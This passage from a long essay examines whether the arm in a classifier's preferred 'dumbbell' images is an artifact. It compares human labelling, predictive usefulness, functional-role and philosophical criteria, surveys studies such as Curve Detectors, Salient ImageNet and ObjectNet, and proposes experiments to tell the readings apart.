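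The theorem also assumes that the viewer has only the extremes, but engineers usually have other evidence. Anyone who has run classifiers A and B on a few photographs of dumbbells on a rack will know which is which. The theorem is therefore an argument against relying on a preferred image alone, as readers of the 2015 post had to do, but not against using the image alongside other evidence.

### Images as hypotheses

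Many people who use feature visualisation would agree with much of this. They say an image suggests what a unit might respond to, and other methods should then test that suggestion. Perhaps the best example is *Curve Detectors*, in which Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in an early layer of Inception-V1. The neurons' preferred images always showed curves, even when a diversity term pushed the images to differ. The researchers hypothesised that these neurons detect curves, each preferring a particular orientation.

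They studied how one of the ten responded to ImageNet photographs. It fired in 11% of cases. They sampled photographs from across its whole range of activation, not only those that activated it most, and found clear curves at the top, flawed or badly oriented ones lower down, and mostly straight lines near zero. Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand by the curves he saw in them, without knowing how strongly the neuron had responded to each. His labels matched the activations well, especially for strong responses.

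The photographs that excited the neuron most included many clocks. Someone who had only those photographs might have concluded that the neuron detects clocks, and the clock would have been an extra part that came from the dataset examples rather than the optimisation. Cammarata and colleagues traced which neurons in the previous layer had driven the response to each photograph, and found that it was a response to the curve. This check isn't fully independent of feature visualisation, because they used it to display the result.

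They therefore also drew their own curves, varying the orientation and curvature. Some simple drawings excited the neuron up to 24 standard deviations more than the average ImageNet image. Angles excited it less, and the response grew as they rounded the angles into curves. Barely visible changes to a drawing could also alter the response dramatically, which they describe as a sign that the detectors are fragile.

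In a follow-up, *Curve Circuits* (2021), researchers worked out from the network's weights how the neurons detect curves, then used the same ideas to build curve neurons by hand. The handmade neurons responded to drawn curves in roughly the same way as the learnt ones. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), which describes additional curve detectors in the same network, again uses both drawn curves and photographs sampled from ten levels of activation.

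This is a good answer to Crook because, although the hypothesis came from exploration, either the drawn curves or the handmade neurons could have refuted it. It also partly answers the objection that researchers who need photographs to check the images might as well use photographs alone. The clocks show how photographs can mislead when two things usually appear together, and the preferred images had no clocks in them. But the patch experiment found no general advantage for synthetic images in this respect, so the curve neurons may be a favourable case.

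Cammarata and colleagues chose to study curves partly because they are easy to draw and because the neurons that detect them are only a few layers from the pixels, which makes it feasible to trace the calculation back to the input. A "dumbbell" output is at the other end of the network, and nobody can draw every combination of dumbbell and arm by varying two numbers. Feature visualisation can be defended as a source of hypotheses, but the 2015 post didn't go on to test its hypothesis, so that defence doesn't support the post's conclusion about the dumbbell images.

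### From hidden units to "dumbbell"

Most of the evidence against the images comes from units inside a network, and only some of it applies to class outputs. Viewers of a hidden unit's images have to work out what the unit responds to, which is harder because some units respond to several unrelated things. With a class output, such as Google's dumbbell images, viewers already know the class, so part of what made the prediction experiments difficult is absent.

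But knowing the label doesn't help people judge whether removing the arm would change the score, or by how much. People were poor at this kind of judgement for hidden units, and there is no obvious reason they would be better at it for a class output. A class score also draws on everything the network has detected in the image, so an extra part could have entered the image through many different units. The comparison of routes through the network did use class outputs, but it covered only ten classes.

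All of these experiments also used Inception-V1, except the matching study, where the general conclusion about hidden units matters more than the network. Geirhos and colleagues say that results might differ for other networks, and nobody seems to have repeated their layer-by-layer comparison on vision transformers. Fel and colleagues found an excess of fine patterns in images made with a vision transformer. This is a reason to be cautious about such networks, but it does not show whether recognisable objects in their images are misleading.

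Those fine patterns are much easier to attribute to the optimiser than an arm is, because a search can produce them without any information about what things in the world look like. (Networks may sometimes use such patterns in real photographs too.) An arm is a large shape with a particular outline, and it has to join a hand that closes around a bar. The vast majority of smooth, skin-coloured shapes don't look like arms, so a search without any information about arms would be extremely unlikely to produce one by chance, let alone in several images of the same class.

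The random noise and the simple constraint that Mordvintsev and colleagues described contain no picture of an arm, so the information about what arms look like must have come from the network. The network had very probably learnt something about arms and connected it with dumbbells closely enough for the search to use it.

Viewers may also have read arms into the images. People readily see limbs and faces in vague shapes, and everyone who wrote about the dumbbells had already read in a post that the pictures contained arms. This could explain why someone would see an arm in a doubtful smear at the edge of an image, but it poorly explains the arms that so many readers recognised straight away.

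The method therefore poorly explains why the 2015 images contain arms at all. It explains much better how prominent the arms are, because the search, the stopping point and the constraints could all have enlarged a small preference in the network. It is also a strong explanation when an extra part is missing, since a penalty could have removed an arm and researchers who prefer clean images have little reason to notice.

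## How researchers decide that a feature is an artifact

Calling the arm an artifact is a judgement, which researchers make in several ways. They may ask people whether the feature is part of the object, check whether it helps to classify new photographs, or work out what it does inside the network. They also rely, usually without saying so, on whether an image makes sense to them. These standards lead to the same conclusion about a source tag on a photograph of a horse, but to different conclusions about the arm.

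### Asking people what is part of the object

The largest studies rely on paid online workers. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi, like Neuhaus and colleagues, started from a network trained to resist tiny misleading changes. Its second-to-last layer has 2,048 neurons, too many to inspect for every class, so they ranked the neurons by how much each one adds to a class score on average:

$$I_{ij} = w_{ij}\,\bar{r}_j(i)$$

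Here *r̄<sub>j</sub>(i)* is the average output of neuron *j* over the training images that the network assigns to class *i*, and *w<sub>ij</sub>* is that neuron's weight in the class score. They kept the top five neurons for each of 232 classes, which gave 1,160 class-neuron pairs.

Five workers judged each pair of class and neuron. They saw a description of the class and the five images that excited the neuron most, with heatmaps that marked in red where it responded. They also saw copies of these images that a program had altered to excite the neuron further, a form of feature visualisation that starts from a photograph. The feature counted as core if most workers said the red area was on the main object, and as spurious if most said it was on a separate object or the background. The workers also had to give reasons for their answers.

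Workers judged 1,000 features core and 160 spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious feature. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the study to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Workers judged 630 of the resulting 5,000 class-feature pairs spurious, across 357 classes.

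Under a majority vote, a feature that split the workers three to two gets the same label as one on which all five agreed. Singla and Feizi print the workers' reasons for only two features, the legs of a barn spider and the feathers of a ruffed grouse. All five workers agreed on both, and neither is a hard case. In a separate check, workers compared heatmaps for images that excited a neuron very strongly with heatmaps for images that excited it less. For 95% of the spurious features, most workers thought that both sets highlighted the same thing. In the larger study, the figure was 96% for core features and 87% for spurious ones. These figures concern what the neuron responds to and don't measure how far people agree on whether that thing belongs to the object.

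Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, also used workers to find out whether a pattern belonged to the object or to its surroundings. Their workers had no heatmap and had to identify what several images had in common. Singla and Feizi object that images can have several things in common, as when photographs of weightlifters all show arms, weights and a gym.

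Wong and colleagues also found a weakness in judging a network by a handful of features. They restricted a network of the type that Singla and Feizi used to the ten most heavily weighted features for each class. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 61% to 29%, so more than half of its accuracy depended on other features. An arm could therefore affect the dumbbell score without appearing among the top five features.

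To fix this, they retrained the last layer so that each class depends on only 20 to 30 features, which lowers accuracy only slightly. They showed people five of the features for an unnamed class and asked which of three photographs the network would rate highest for that class. People were right 63% of the time with the retrained layer and 36% with the ordinary one. Guessing would give 33%.

### How the question shapes the answer

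Singla and Feizi first told workers that a feature was spurious if removing it would not change the object's label. Workers marked a dog's limbs as spurious, because a dog is still recognisable without them. The same reasoning would exclude the arm, since a dumbbell without an arm is still a dumbbell, but a test that also excludes a dog's legs is no good for deciding what belongs to a category. Singla and Feizi then redefined a core feature as one that is always part of the object's definition, and a spurious feature as one that is likely to appear with the object without being part of it.

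The questionnaire also gave examples: a tree branch is not part of a bird, flowers are not part of a groom, and legs are not part of a maillot, a garment that dancers wear. People make maillots to go on a body, much as they make dumbbells to go in a hand. Workers who read the maillot example and then saw a red patch on a forearm beside a dumbbell would have known which answer the researchers expected. The study of all thousand classes must have included five features for "dumbbell", but the workers' votes on them aren't independent evidence about arms.

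The labels measure how well a network stays within the boundary that people draw around an object when asked about its parts, which is useful to an engineer who wants the network to do that. They can't show that the category excludes the arm, because the instructions already treat anything that isn't part of the object as spurious. Someone who thinks the arm belongs to the category could still choose "separate object" without contradicting themselves, because the questionnaire had no option for something that belongs to the concept without being part of the object.

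An appendix to *Salient ImageNet* gives a more formal definition that doesn't mention parts. Let *L* be the label, *C* the core features and *S* the spurious ones. Then

$$P(L \mid C, S) = P(L \mid C)$$

Under the formal definition, spurious features provide no further information about the label once the core features are known. The arm in the earlier invented example is therefore not spurious. When a bar and weights were visible, an arm raised the probability of "dumbbell" from 83% to 97%, because a bar with weights could also belong to another object, such as a barbell. If the core features included the exact length of the bar, they might be enough to determine the label, and the arm would then be spurious. Singla and Feizi call the formal definition incomplete, and workers did not use it, but their paper still contains two definitions that can classify the arm differently.

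Under both definitions, a feature is spurious only relative to a class. Singla and colleagues show one neuron that seems to respond to mountains. Workers judged it core for "valley" and "volcano" but spurious for "marmot" and "Alpine ibex".

### Adding noise to one region

Workers' labels alone don't show whether a network relies on a feature. To test this, Singla and Feizi added random noise to the area that the heatmap marked:

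$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

Here *x* is the photograph, *z* is random noise, and *m* is a mask with values from 0 to 1 that confines the noise to the marked area. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and σ sets the strength of the noise. The researchers added noise rather than blacking out the area because networks have not trained on photographs with black patches, and any mistakes might come from that unfamiliarity.

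Singla and Feizi's clearest case is the drake, a male duck. ResNet50 classified 95.4% of the clean drake images correctly. Noise on any one of the spurious features, such as the water, cut accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on a core feature, such as the head, cut it by at most 4.6. Across all the classes, four networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious areas as on core areas. They concluded that trained networks do not distinguish between the two.

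Singla and colleagues overturned that conclusion. They pointed out that the two averages came from different sets of images, that some core and spurious masks overlapped, and that the spurious masks were less reliable. They repeated the test using the same images for both averages, widened the core area to cover more of the object, and treated everything outside it as spurious. In all 42 networks they tested, noise on the core area now did more harm than noise elsewhere. ResNet50 lost 35 points from noise on the core area and 8 from noise outside it.

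Some networks resist noise of any kind, which shrinks the gap between the two results. Singla and colleagues therefore compared the gap with the largest one possible:

$$\text{relative core sensitivity} = \frac{a_C - a_S}{2\min(\bar{a},\,1-\bar{a})}$$

Here *a<sub>C</sub>* is the accuracy with noise outside the core area, *a<sub>S</sub>* is the accuracy with noise on it, and *ā* is the average of the two. Convolutional networks averaged 0.41 and vision transformers 0.23, which suggests that transformers rely more on an object's surroundings.

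These are good tests of what a network uses, but whether a result counts as a fault still depends on the workers' labels. If workers had labelled the water as part of the drake category, the same 41.5-point drop would have been evidence that the network had learnt drakes well.

A feature that researchers call spurious can also help a network classify an image correctly. Singla and colleagues describe a photograph in which most of a matchstick is outside the frame, but the network labels it correctly because of the flame. To see how common this is, they compared images that a network wrongly assigned to a class with images it correctly assigned to that class. For 84 classes, the wrongly assigned ones activated the spurious features more and the core features less, so the spurious features had probably misled the network. For 17 classes the pattern was reversed, and the spurious features had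 helped to correct the core ones. Singla and colleagues warn that removing every spurious feature could have unintended consequences.

### Patterns that predict but that people cannot see

Another approach ignores human judgement and checks whether a feature predicts the right label on new photographs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) used this standard in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* to defend patterns that look like nothing recognisable. They studied adversarial examples, which are images altered to make a network misclassify them, but so slightly that people notice no difference.

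Their definitions are for a task with two classes. Let the label *y* be +1 or −1, let *f(x)* be a number computed from image *x*, and let *D* be the source of the images. The feature *f* is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\bigl[\,y\,f(x)\,\bigr] \ge \rho$$

for some positive number ρ, which means that *f* tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if this still holds after the most damaging small change δ to each image:

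$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Bigl[\,\inf_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Bigr] \ge \gamma$$

for some γ of at least zero. A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second.

To show that such features exist in ordinary photographs, Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs until a trained network mislabelled them. A photograph of a dog, for example, might gain a faint pattern that made the network label it "cat". They gave each altered photograph the network's wrong label and trained a second network only on these images. Nearly every label was wrong to a person, yet the second network classified unaltered photographs reliably. It could have learnt about cats only from the faint patterns, so real photographs of cats must contain similar ones.

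They also built a training set from which they tried to remove the non-robust features. Networks trained on it were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs, as expected if those features carry real information.

Other researchers repeated the experiments and got much the same results, but disputed what the results mean. Eric Wallace argued that the wrong labels came from a network trained on correct ones, so information could have passed from the first network to the second. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this but replied that only the non-robust features could have carried that information. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) rejects their conclusion and extends the question to networks trained without labels. A pattern that helped only networks trained with labels would look more like a product of that training than a real feature of cats.

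Prediction has a weakness as a criterion for artifacts, because both definitions average over *D*, and researchers usually draw their new photographs from the same source as the old ones. The source tag on the horse photographs would count as useful because it predicted "horse" in that collection, and it stops predicting "horse" only in photographs from elsewhere. An arm would probably predict "dumbbell" more reliably, because people lift dumbbells with their arms in photographs from any source, although the strength of the connection would vary.

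### Lens flares and emeralds

Buckner argues that a predictive pattern can still be an artifact. He compares such patterns to lens flares, the bright spots and streaks that appear in a photograph when strong light scatters inside the lens. A flare is good evidence of a bright light in or near the frame, but the light and the camera produce it together, and nothing in the scene looks like it. Some of the patterns in the experiments by Ilyas and colleagues may arise in a similar way, with the network in place of the camera.

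In a further sense, an "artifact" is a pattern that comes from the way a network processes photographs, rather than from the visualisation program or from which photographs someone happened to collect. A better search or dataset therefore wouldn't necessarily remove it.

Buckner's other example is the Gibbs phenomenon, which appears when engineers approximate a signal by adding up waves. Where the signal jumps suddenly, the sum overshoots. Adding more waves narrows the overshoot, but no finite number removes it. The overshoot shows correctly where the jump is but gives the wrong height for the signal there. In a recording of a heartbeat, it might help to time the beats, but using it to set a pacemaker's voltage could be a serious mistake. Whether to use or remove an artifact therefore depends on the purpose, and people can use one safely only when they know where it comes from.

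Buckner connects the problem with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". A thing is "grue" if it is green before some future time *t* or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The riddle is why these emeralds support the claim that all emeralds are green but not the claim that all emeralds are grue. The mention of a time in the definition of "grue" doesn't explain the difference, because someone who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would have to mention a time to define "green". Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in their habits of classifying things.

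The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that we have some reason to trust our sense of which things are alike, because evolution shaped it to favour similarities that were useful to track. But he also expected mature sciences to stop relying on it. Buckner suggests that networks may offer a different starting point, because they can detect useful patterns that people never evolved to notice.

The photographs of dumbbells also fit more than one rule, including "a bar with two weights" and "a bar with two weights, especially in a hand". Nothing in the photographs shows that the shorter rule is the essence of a dumbbell, and people prefer it because of how they name and sort things. This is a reason for caution about calling the longer rule an error. But the arm is an easier case than the emeralds, because anyone can photograph a dumbbell on a rack today without having to wait until time *t*.

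The comparison with lens flares also fits the arm poorly, because people see arms easily and the arms were in front of the camera. Buckner recommends testing for artifacts by triangulation, which means training networks with different designs and settings and trusting the features that keep appearing more. If arms appeared in the preferred images of many designs, the quirks of any one design would be unlikely to explain them. But networks trained on the same photographs can all learn the same accidental patterns, as the empty bird feeders showed, so agreement among networks doesn't rule out an artifact of training.

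### What a feature does inside the network

A predictive feature may be present in the photographs without the network using it. Freiesleben therefore sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must become active when the network receives instances of the concept (co-activation), and removing or altering the part must remove or change the concept's effect on the network's predictions (functional role). For example, a part that represents addition would be active whenever the network adds, and without it the network would fail addition problems it used to solve.

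For the arm to have a functional role, some part of the dumbbell network would have to respond to arms, and switching that part off would have to change the scores of photographs in which someone holds a dumbbell. A preferred image can at best suggest that some part responds to arms. Freiesleben's main complaint is that such images give no information about functional role.

His example of how weak co-activation can be is network dissection, a method developed by Bau and colleagues. The method compares the area *A* where a unit responds strongly with the area *H* that a person has outlined as, say, an airplane:

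$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap H|}{|A \cup H|}$$

A value of 1 means the two areas match exactly. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector at 0.04 or above, and the best examples they showed reached only about 0.30. In one network, as many as 37 units qualified as airplane detectors. When the researchers later switched units off, performance on the affected classes fell by about 8% on average and by 50% in one extreme case.

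The network may use the concept even if the drop is small, because the information may be spread over many units. Freiesleben concludes that networks may well learn human concepts but probably don't store them in single units. So even if researchers found no arm unit in the dumbbell network, it could still rely on arms.

Even a feature that met both conditions might be entirely appropriate. Of Freiesleben's four kinds of feature, the arm seems to fit best under likely cues that people also use, as they use shoelaces to recognise shoes. But most dumbbells sit untouched on a rack for most of the day. If arms are much more common in photographs of dumbbells than around real ones, they could be a real cue that the dataset overweights. The classification applies to whole features, so it has no category for one that is partly a real cue and partly an exaggeration.

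Freiesleben also suggests that networks often fail to learn which features should overrule others. If someone adds a gibbon-like texture to a photograph of a panda, the panda's shape should still determine the answer. For a working classifier, getting this priority right may matter more than what kind of feature the arm is, because an arm does little harm if the absence of weights always overrules it.

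### One picture, several descriptions

All of these procedures require someone to say what the feature is, usually from only a few pictures. In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) argues that this makes the methods unreliable. He relies on the philosophers' distinction between a concept's meaning and its extension, the collection of things that fall under it. A set of examples is a small part of an extension and is compatible with many different meanings. Where people see a plane, Räz writes, a network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Freiesleben makes a similar point about basketballs. If they are the only orange things in a set of examples, an apparent basketball detector may just detect orange.

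A picture of someone exercising with a dumbbell is open to several descriptions in the same way.

| Picture | "Dumbbell" | "Held dumbbell" | "Weightlifting" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone exercising with a dumbbell | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Someone putting a dumbbell back on a shelf | Fits | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| A dumbbell on the floor | Fits | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |
| Someone lifting a barbell | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | Fits |

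Mordvintsev and colleagues saw a dumbbell with a weightlifter's arm in the 2015 images. If they were right, the images all belong in the top row, where the three descriptions can't be told apart. Readers call the arm extra because they know the label was "dumbbell". If the label had been "weightlifting", the same images would have looked like a success, and a picture of a dumbbell alone would have seemed incomplete.

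More pictures would rule out some descriptions but never all of them. "A dumbbell or a dog toy of the same shape" fits every row that "dumbbell" fits. Räz, following the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, adds that the best explanation on a list may be false if the true one isn't on it. The three readings of the image all describe the extra part as an arm, but the network may have learnt something people have no word for, such as a smooth, tapering shape that meets a bar.

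Räz recommends combining methods that go wrong in different ways. Feature visualisation, for example, depends on an optimisation, unlike concept activation vectors, which are directions in a layer's activations that separate examples of a concept from other images. If both methods pointed to arms, the description would be more credible, though Räz cautions that agreement between methods is only as reliable as the methods themselves.

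### What follows for the arm

Applied to the arm, the criteria give different answers, partly because they disagree about what an artifact is.

| Criterion | A feature is an artifact if | Verdict on the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' judgement | it appears with the object but isn't part of it | An artifact of training |
| Prediction on new photographs | it doesn't help to predict the label | Not an artifact, if arms accompany dumbbells there too |
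| Buckner's account | the network's processing helps to create it | Probably not an artifact |
| Freiesleben's four kinds | it is peculiar to the dataset | Probably not an artifact, though the dataset may exaggerate it |

The table omits Freiesleben's two conditions because they determine only whether the network represents arms. Räz's argument applies to every row, since each verdict depends on "arm" being the right description of what the network learnt.

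Workers' judgement and prediction conflict most sharply as criteria. They always conflict when a feature is a separate object but also an excellent cue for the category. More data wouldn't resolve this. If arms appeared with dumbbells in photographs from every source, there would be stronger predictive grounds for treating the arm as a genuine feature, but the workers would still be right that it isn't part of a dumbbell.

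Researchers don't apply the workers' standard consistently. Bau and colleagues found that a network had developed an airplane detector while it learnt to classify scenes such as "airfield" and "hangar". An airplane is not part of a hangar, so workers who followed the instructions in *Salient ImageNet* should call the airplane spurious. Räz counts such cases as evidence that networks learn how concepts relate to one another, which on his account is part of what concepts mean. Wong and colleagues examined the features that a network used to recognise a quill and listed a glass bottle in the background among the "salient class characteristics". A bottle is not part of a quill either, but they took it as a sign that their method had picked out sensible features. Mordvintsev and colleagues, however, called the arms in the dumbbell images a failure, because they had expected the network to keep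 only the dumbbell.

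## Tests that would tell the readings apart

The readings of the arm differ on whether the preferred image is faithful to the network, whether the network relies on arms when it scores photographs, and whether people's category includes the arm. Experiments could answer these three questions, but not the remaining question of whether a classifier should match the physical object, people's category or the labels it trained on.

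### Four photographs of a bench

A researcher could test reliance with four photographs: a dumbbell on a bench, someone's hand and forearm holding it there, the same person holding out an empty hand in the same pose, and the bench alone. The table gives each reading's predictions for the network's dumbbell score on these photographs and for two other experiments. The predictions for the method reading assume its strict form, in which the network doesn't favour arms at all.

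| Test | Failure reading | Category reading | Method reading | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dumbbell alone | Lower than with an arm, perhaps too low for "dumbbell" | Lower than with an arm, but still "dumbbell" | Same as with an arm | Failure and category, unless the network misses the dumbbell |
| Dumbbell with arm | Highest score | Highest score | No higher than the dumbbell alone | Failure and category |
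| Arm alone | Higher than neither, perhaps high enough for "dumbbell" | Higher than neither, but not "dumbbell" | Same as neither | Failure and category, unless the network answers "dumbbell" |
| Neither | Low | Low | Low | All three |
| New search with a different regulariser | Arm usually stays | Arm usually stays | Arm goes or changes greatly | Failure and category |
| Retraining on dumbbell pictures without arms | Arm goes | Arm goes | Arm stays | Failure and category |

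These experiments test the method reading well, because it differs from the other two in every row but one. They separate the failure and category readings much less well, because those differ only if the network makes a mistake that people wouldn't make. Missing the dumbbell on the bench or finding one in the empty hand would count heavily against the category reading. If the network made neither mistake, someone who regards any preference for arms as a fault could still object to the category reading.

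A milder version of the method reading holds that the search exaggerated a small preference. It predicts the same order of scores as the other two readings, with smaller gaps, so the size of the gaps matters as well as their direction. Let *S<sub>DA</sub>* be the score for the dumbbell with an arm, *S<sub>D</sub>* for the dumbbell alone, *S<sub>A</sub>* for the arm alone and *S*<sub>0</sub> for neither. The arm adds *S<sub>DA</sub>* − *S<sub>D</sub>* when a dumbbell is present and *S<sub>A</sub>* − *S*<sub>0</sub> when it isn't. The difference between these is

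$$I = (S_{DA} - S_{D}) - (S_{A} - S_{0})$$

In the invented classifier from earlier, the arm adds 1.8 in both cases, so *I* is zero. A positive *I* would mean that a hand counts for more when it is holding a dumbbell than when it is empty. This would be closer to what people know, because they connect dumbbells specifically with hands that hold them. But a network could learn the combination from photographs, so a positive *I* wouldn't prove that the network shares the human concept.

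An arm might raise the score for "barbell" as much as the score for "dumbbell", so the researcher should compare log-odds, which take the other classes into account. A hand also hides part of the grip, which could lower the log-odds for "dumbbell" and cancel any increase from the arm, so that the arm seems to make no difference. Photographing the dumbbell with a cloth over the same part of the grip would show how large this effect is. The researcher would also have to repeat all this with many dumbbells, people and rooms, because a single setting would be weak evidence.

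### Changing the regulariser or the training photographs

The two experiments at the bottom of the table are harder to interpret than they look. If arms keep appearing under very different regularisers, they probably come from the network. If they vanish under one regulariser, either the earlier method added them or the new one suppressed a small but real preference for them. Raising the penalty gradually and noting when each object disappears would be more informative. In the invented classifier, the bar and weights add 12.2 to the score and the arm adds 1.8, so an equal penalty on each would remove the arm long before the weights. Real penalties depend on pixels, not objects, so the order of disappearance is only a rough guide to what most affects the network's output.

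Retraining on pictures without arms has a less obvious problem. Let *p* be the share of dumbbell photographs that show an arm and *q* the share of all other photographs that do. If the arm and the dumbbell are separate cues, as they are in the invented example, the arm's weight in the class score is

$$w_{\text{arm}} = \ln\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}$$

With *p* at 60% and *q* at 20%, the weight is 1.8, as before. If the researcher removes nearly all the arms from the dumbbell photographs, so that *p* is 1%, the weight becomes −3.2. The new network treats arms as evidence against "dumbbell" rather than ignoring them, and it may miss a dumbbell in someone's hand. Its feature visualisation would have no arm, so the fault would seem to be gone.

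Since the weight is zero only when *p* equals *q*, a better experiment would train several networks with different values of *p* and check whether the arm starts to appear in the preferred image once *p* passes *q*. That result would trace the arm to the photographs, as supporters of both the failure and category readings expect. They would still disagree about whether balancing the photographs had removed an error or something people know about dumbbells.

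### Counting arms in ImageNet

Anyone with the photographs can count *p* and *q*. Neither Mordvintsev and colleagues nor Popular Science gave a count. It is uncertain whether anyone has since counted the hands and arms in ImageNet's dumbbell photographs or run the four-image test on that class. Studies that covered all thousand classes must have included dumbbells, so their data may already contain the numbers.

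A rough count would be quick, because the 50,000 ImageNet photographs that researchers use for testing include only about 50 per class. If 30 of the 50 dumbbell photographs showed an arm, the true share would probably lie between 46% and 74%. If arms appear in about 20% of the other photographs, that range would be narrow enough to tell whether *p* is above *q*, but somebody would have to count those photographs too. The barbell photographs matter most, because barbells are what a network is most likely to confuse with dumbbells.

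The same photographs could be used instead of the picture of the arm alone. In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) plotted a small ImageNet classifier's "Siberian husky" score for all 50,000 of them. The highest-scoring photograph belonged to a different class, "dogsled", and showed several dogs. Photographs with snowy backgrounds also scored highly, which Bykov and colleagues describe as a potential spurious correlation. Someone could do the same for "dumbbell", leave out the photographs that contain dumbbells, and see whether those with arms rank above the rest. The result would be suggestive at best, because photographs with bare arms are also more likely to show gyms, and a photograph without a dumbbell can have a high score that is still far too low for the network to classify it as "dumbbell".

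### Objects photographed away from their usual settings

ObjectNet, a collection of test pictures, is the largest experiment that resembles the photograph of the dumbbell alone. For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid online workers to photograph household objects in their own homes. Instructions on the workers' phones specified a randomly chosen room type out of four, one of 50 rotations and one of three viewpoints, so an object could end up upside down in a bathroom. After discarding about half the pictures, the researchers had 50,000, covering 313 kinds of object, 113 of which match ImageNet classes.

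They tested six networks from 2012 to 2018 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet. On the matching classes, the networks did 40 to 45% worse than on ImageNet's own photographs. ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet50, got 29% right. In a preliminary test, seven people identified about 95% of the objects. This is good evidence that networks of that period depended on the usual ways of photographing things, and that people depend on them much less.

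Barbu and colleagues also estimated how much each change affected accuracy. It differed by about 15% between the best and worst rooms, 15% between viewpoints and 20% between rotations. These figures are probably too high, because they ranked the conditions separately for each class before averaging. With only about 40 photographs per class in each kind of room, one room would come out best by chance even if rooms made no difference.

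Researchers also dispute what the drop measures. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, argues that the networks were trained to name a single object but tested on cluttered scenes containing several. Barbu and colleagues had described most of their objects as centred and many of the backgrounds as fairly uncluttered. In *Contemplating real-world object classification*, Borji (2021) ran networks on the isolated objects instead of the whole scenes, and performance improved by around 20 to 30%. The networks still did badly, and Borji found many of the pictures hard even for people. The improvement suggests that surroundings hurt performance, but isolating an object also removes other objects that the network might reasonably have named.

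Later models have done better. HyperAI's undated results table, *Image Classification On Objectnet*, includes a score of 53.9% for a vision transformer, and current models may well exceed that. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) tested networks on pictures of rotated 3D objects and found that those that do best on ImageNet also recognised objects at odd angles better than weak ones did. CLIP models were an exception and did worse on those pictures than their results elsewhere would suggest.

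ObjectNet might also help test the dumbbell case, because one of its classes is "weight (exercise)", though that could include kettlebells. Barbu and colleagues did not tell workers how to keep objects in position, so some held them and others propped them up. They acknowledge that workers were more likely to hold some kinds of object than others. Someone could sort the photographs of exercise weights into held and propped and compare a network's scores on the two groups. But workers presumably used their hands mostly for awkward rotations, which lower networks' scores anyway. A fair comparison would need held and propped weights at the same angles, and about 160 photographs per class may not provide enough matches.

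### Whole images and outlined objects

*Probing the Probes* used feature visualisation, which ObjectNet did not, and varied the search target while keeping the network and the search program the same. The network was ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. The experiment fitted a concept activation vector, or direction, for each of 148 kinds of object, such as cars, boats and horses.

The usual way to find a direction is to give a simple classifier 50 images that contain the object and 50 that don't, without marking where the object is. The alternative in *Probing the Probes* also uses outlines of the objects. For each position (*h*, *w*) in the image, it adds up the evidence from all the channels:

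$$\phi_{hw} = \sum_{c} v_{chw}\,z_{chw}$$

*z<sub>chw</sub>* is the activation of channel *c* at that position, and *v<sub>chw</sub>* is the direction's weight for that activation. Training adjusts the weights until the evidence is high inside the outline and low outside it.

The two kinds of direction gave different preferred images, with more water around the boats, more road around the cars and more grass or hay around the horses when the directions were learnt from whole images. Both sets of images came from the same search procedure, so the procedure alone can't explain the extra background. This counts against the strict method reading, although the comparison was by eye and the targets were directions that researchers had fitted, not class outputs.

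The next table shows how well each kind of direction could tell whether an object was present. Guessing would give 50%.

| How the direction was learnt | Ordinary images | Random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| From whole images | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| From outlined objects | 63.3% | 59.0% |

Directions learnt from whole images were far more accurate on ordinary images than those learnt from outlined objects, but their accuracy fell almost to chance when the backgrounds changed. The accuracy of the directions learnt from outlined objects barely changed, but it was never high. These directions also tended to respond to textures, such as the shiny metal of a car, which *Probing the Probes* cautions may not capture the essence of a concept. Similarly, a preferred image of a dumbbell without an arm could come from a direction for shiny metal, which would be a poor dumbbell detector.

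A further experiment tested how well a classifier could learn to recognise an object from its surroundings alone. The researchers collected images that the first classifier had wrongly flagged as containing a horse, for example, and trained a second classifier to recognise them. Although the second classifier had never been given a horse as an example, it could tell real horse images from others almost as well as the first. Across all the objects, the second classifiers were right 74% of the time and the first 81%. Like the photograph of the arm alone, but on a larger scale, this experiment shows that accuracy on ordinary photographs is a poor guide to whether a classifier has found the object or the things that usually appear with it. However, the first classifiers had only 100 training images each, and a class output trained on many more may depend less on those things.

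### A unit that responds to hands

The finding closest to the dumbbell's arm comes from Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl (2025), in *BlueGlass*, a set of tools for checking AI models. They examined Grounding DINO, a model that draws boxes around objects in a picture and names them. To get units easier to interpret, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations in terms of a larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. For each unit, they looked at the 64 boxes that activated it most in a standard collection of everyday photographs.

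One unit responded strongly to boxes that contained hands. It was often active when the model predicted an object that people hold, such as a knife or a mobile phone, even if the object was missing or hard to see. Nandigramwar and colleagues call this a spurious correlation and suggest that the model may sometimes use a hand as a shortcut.

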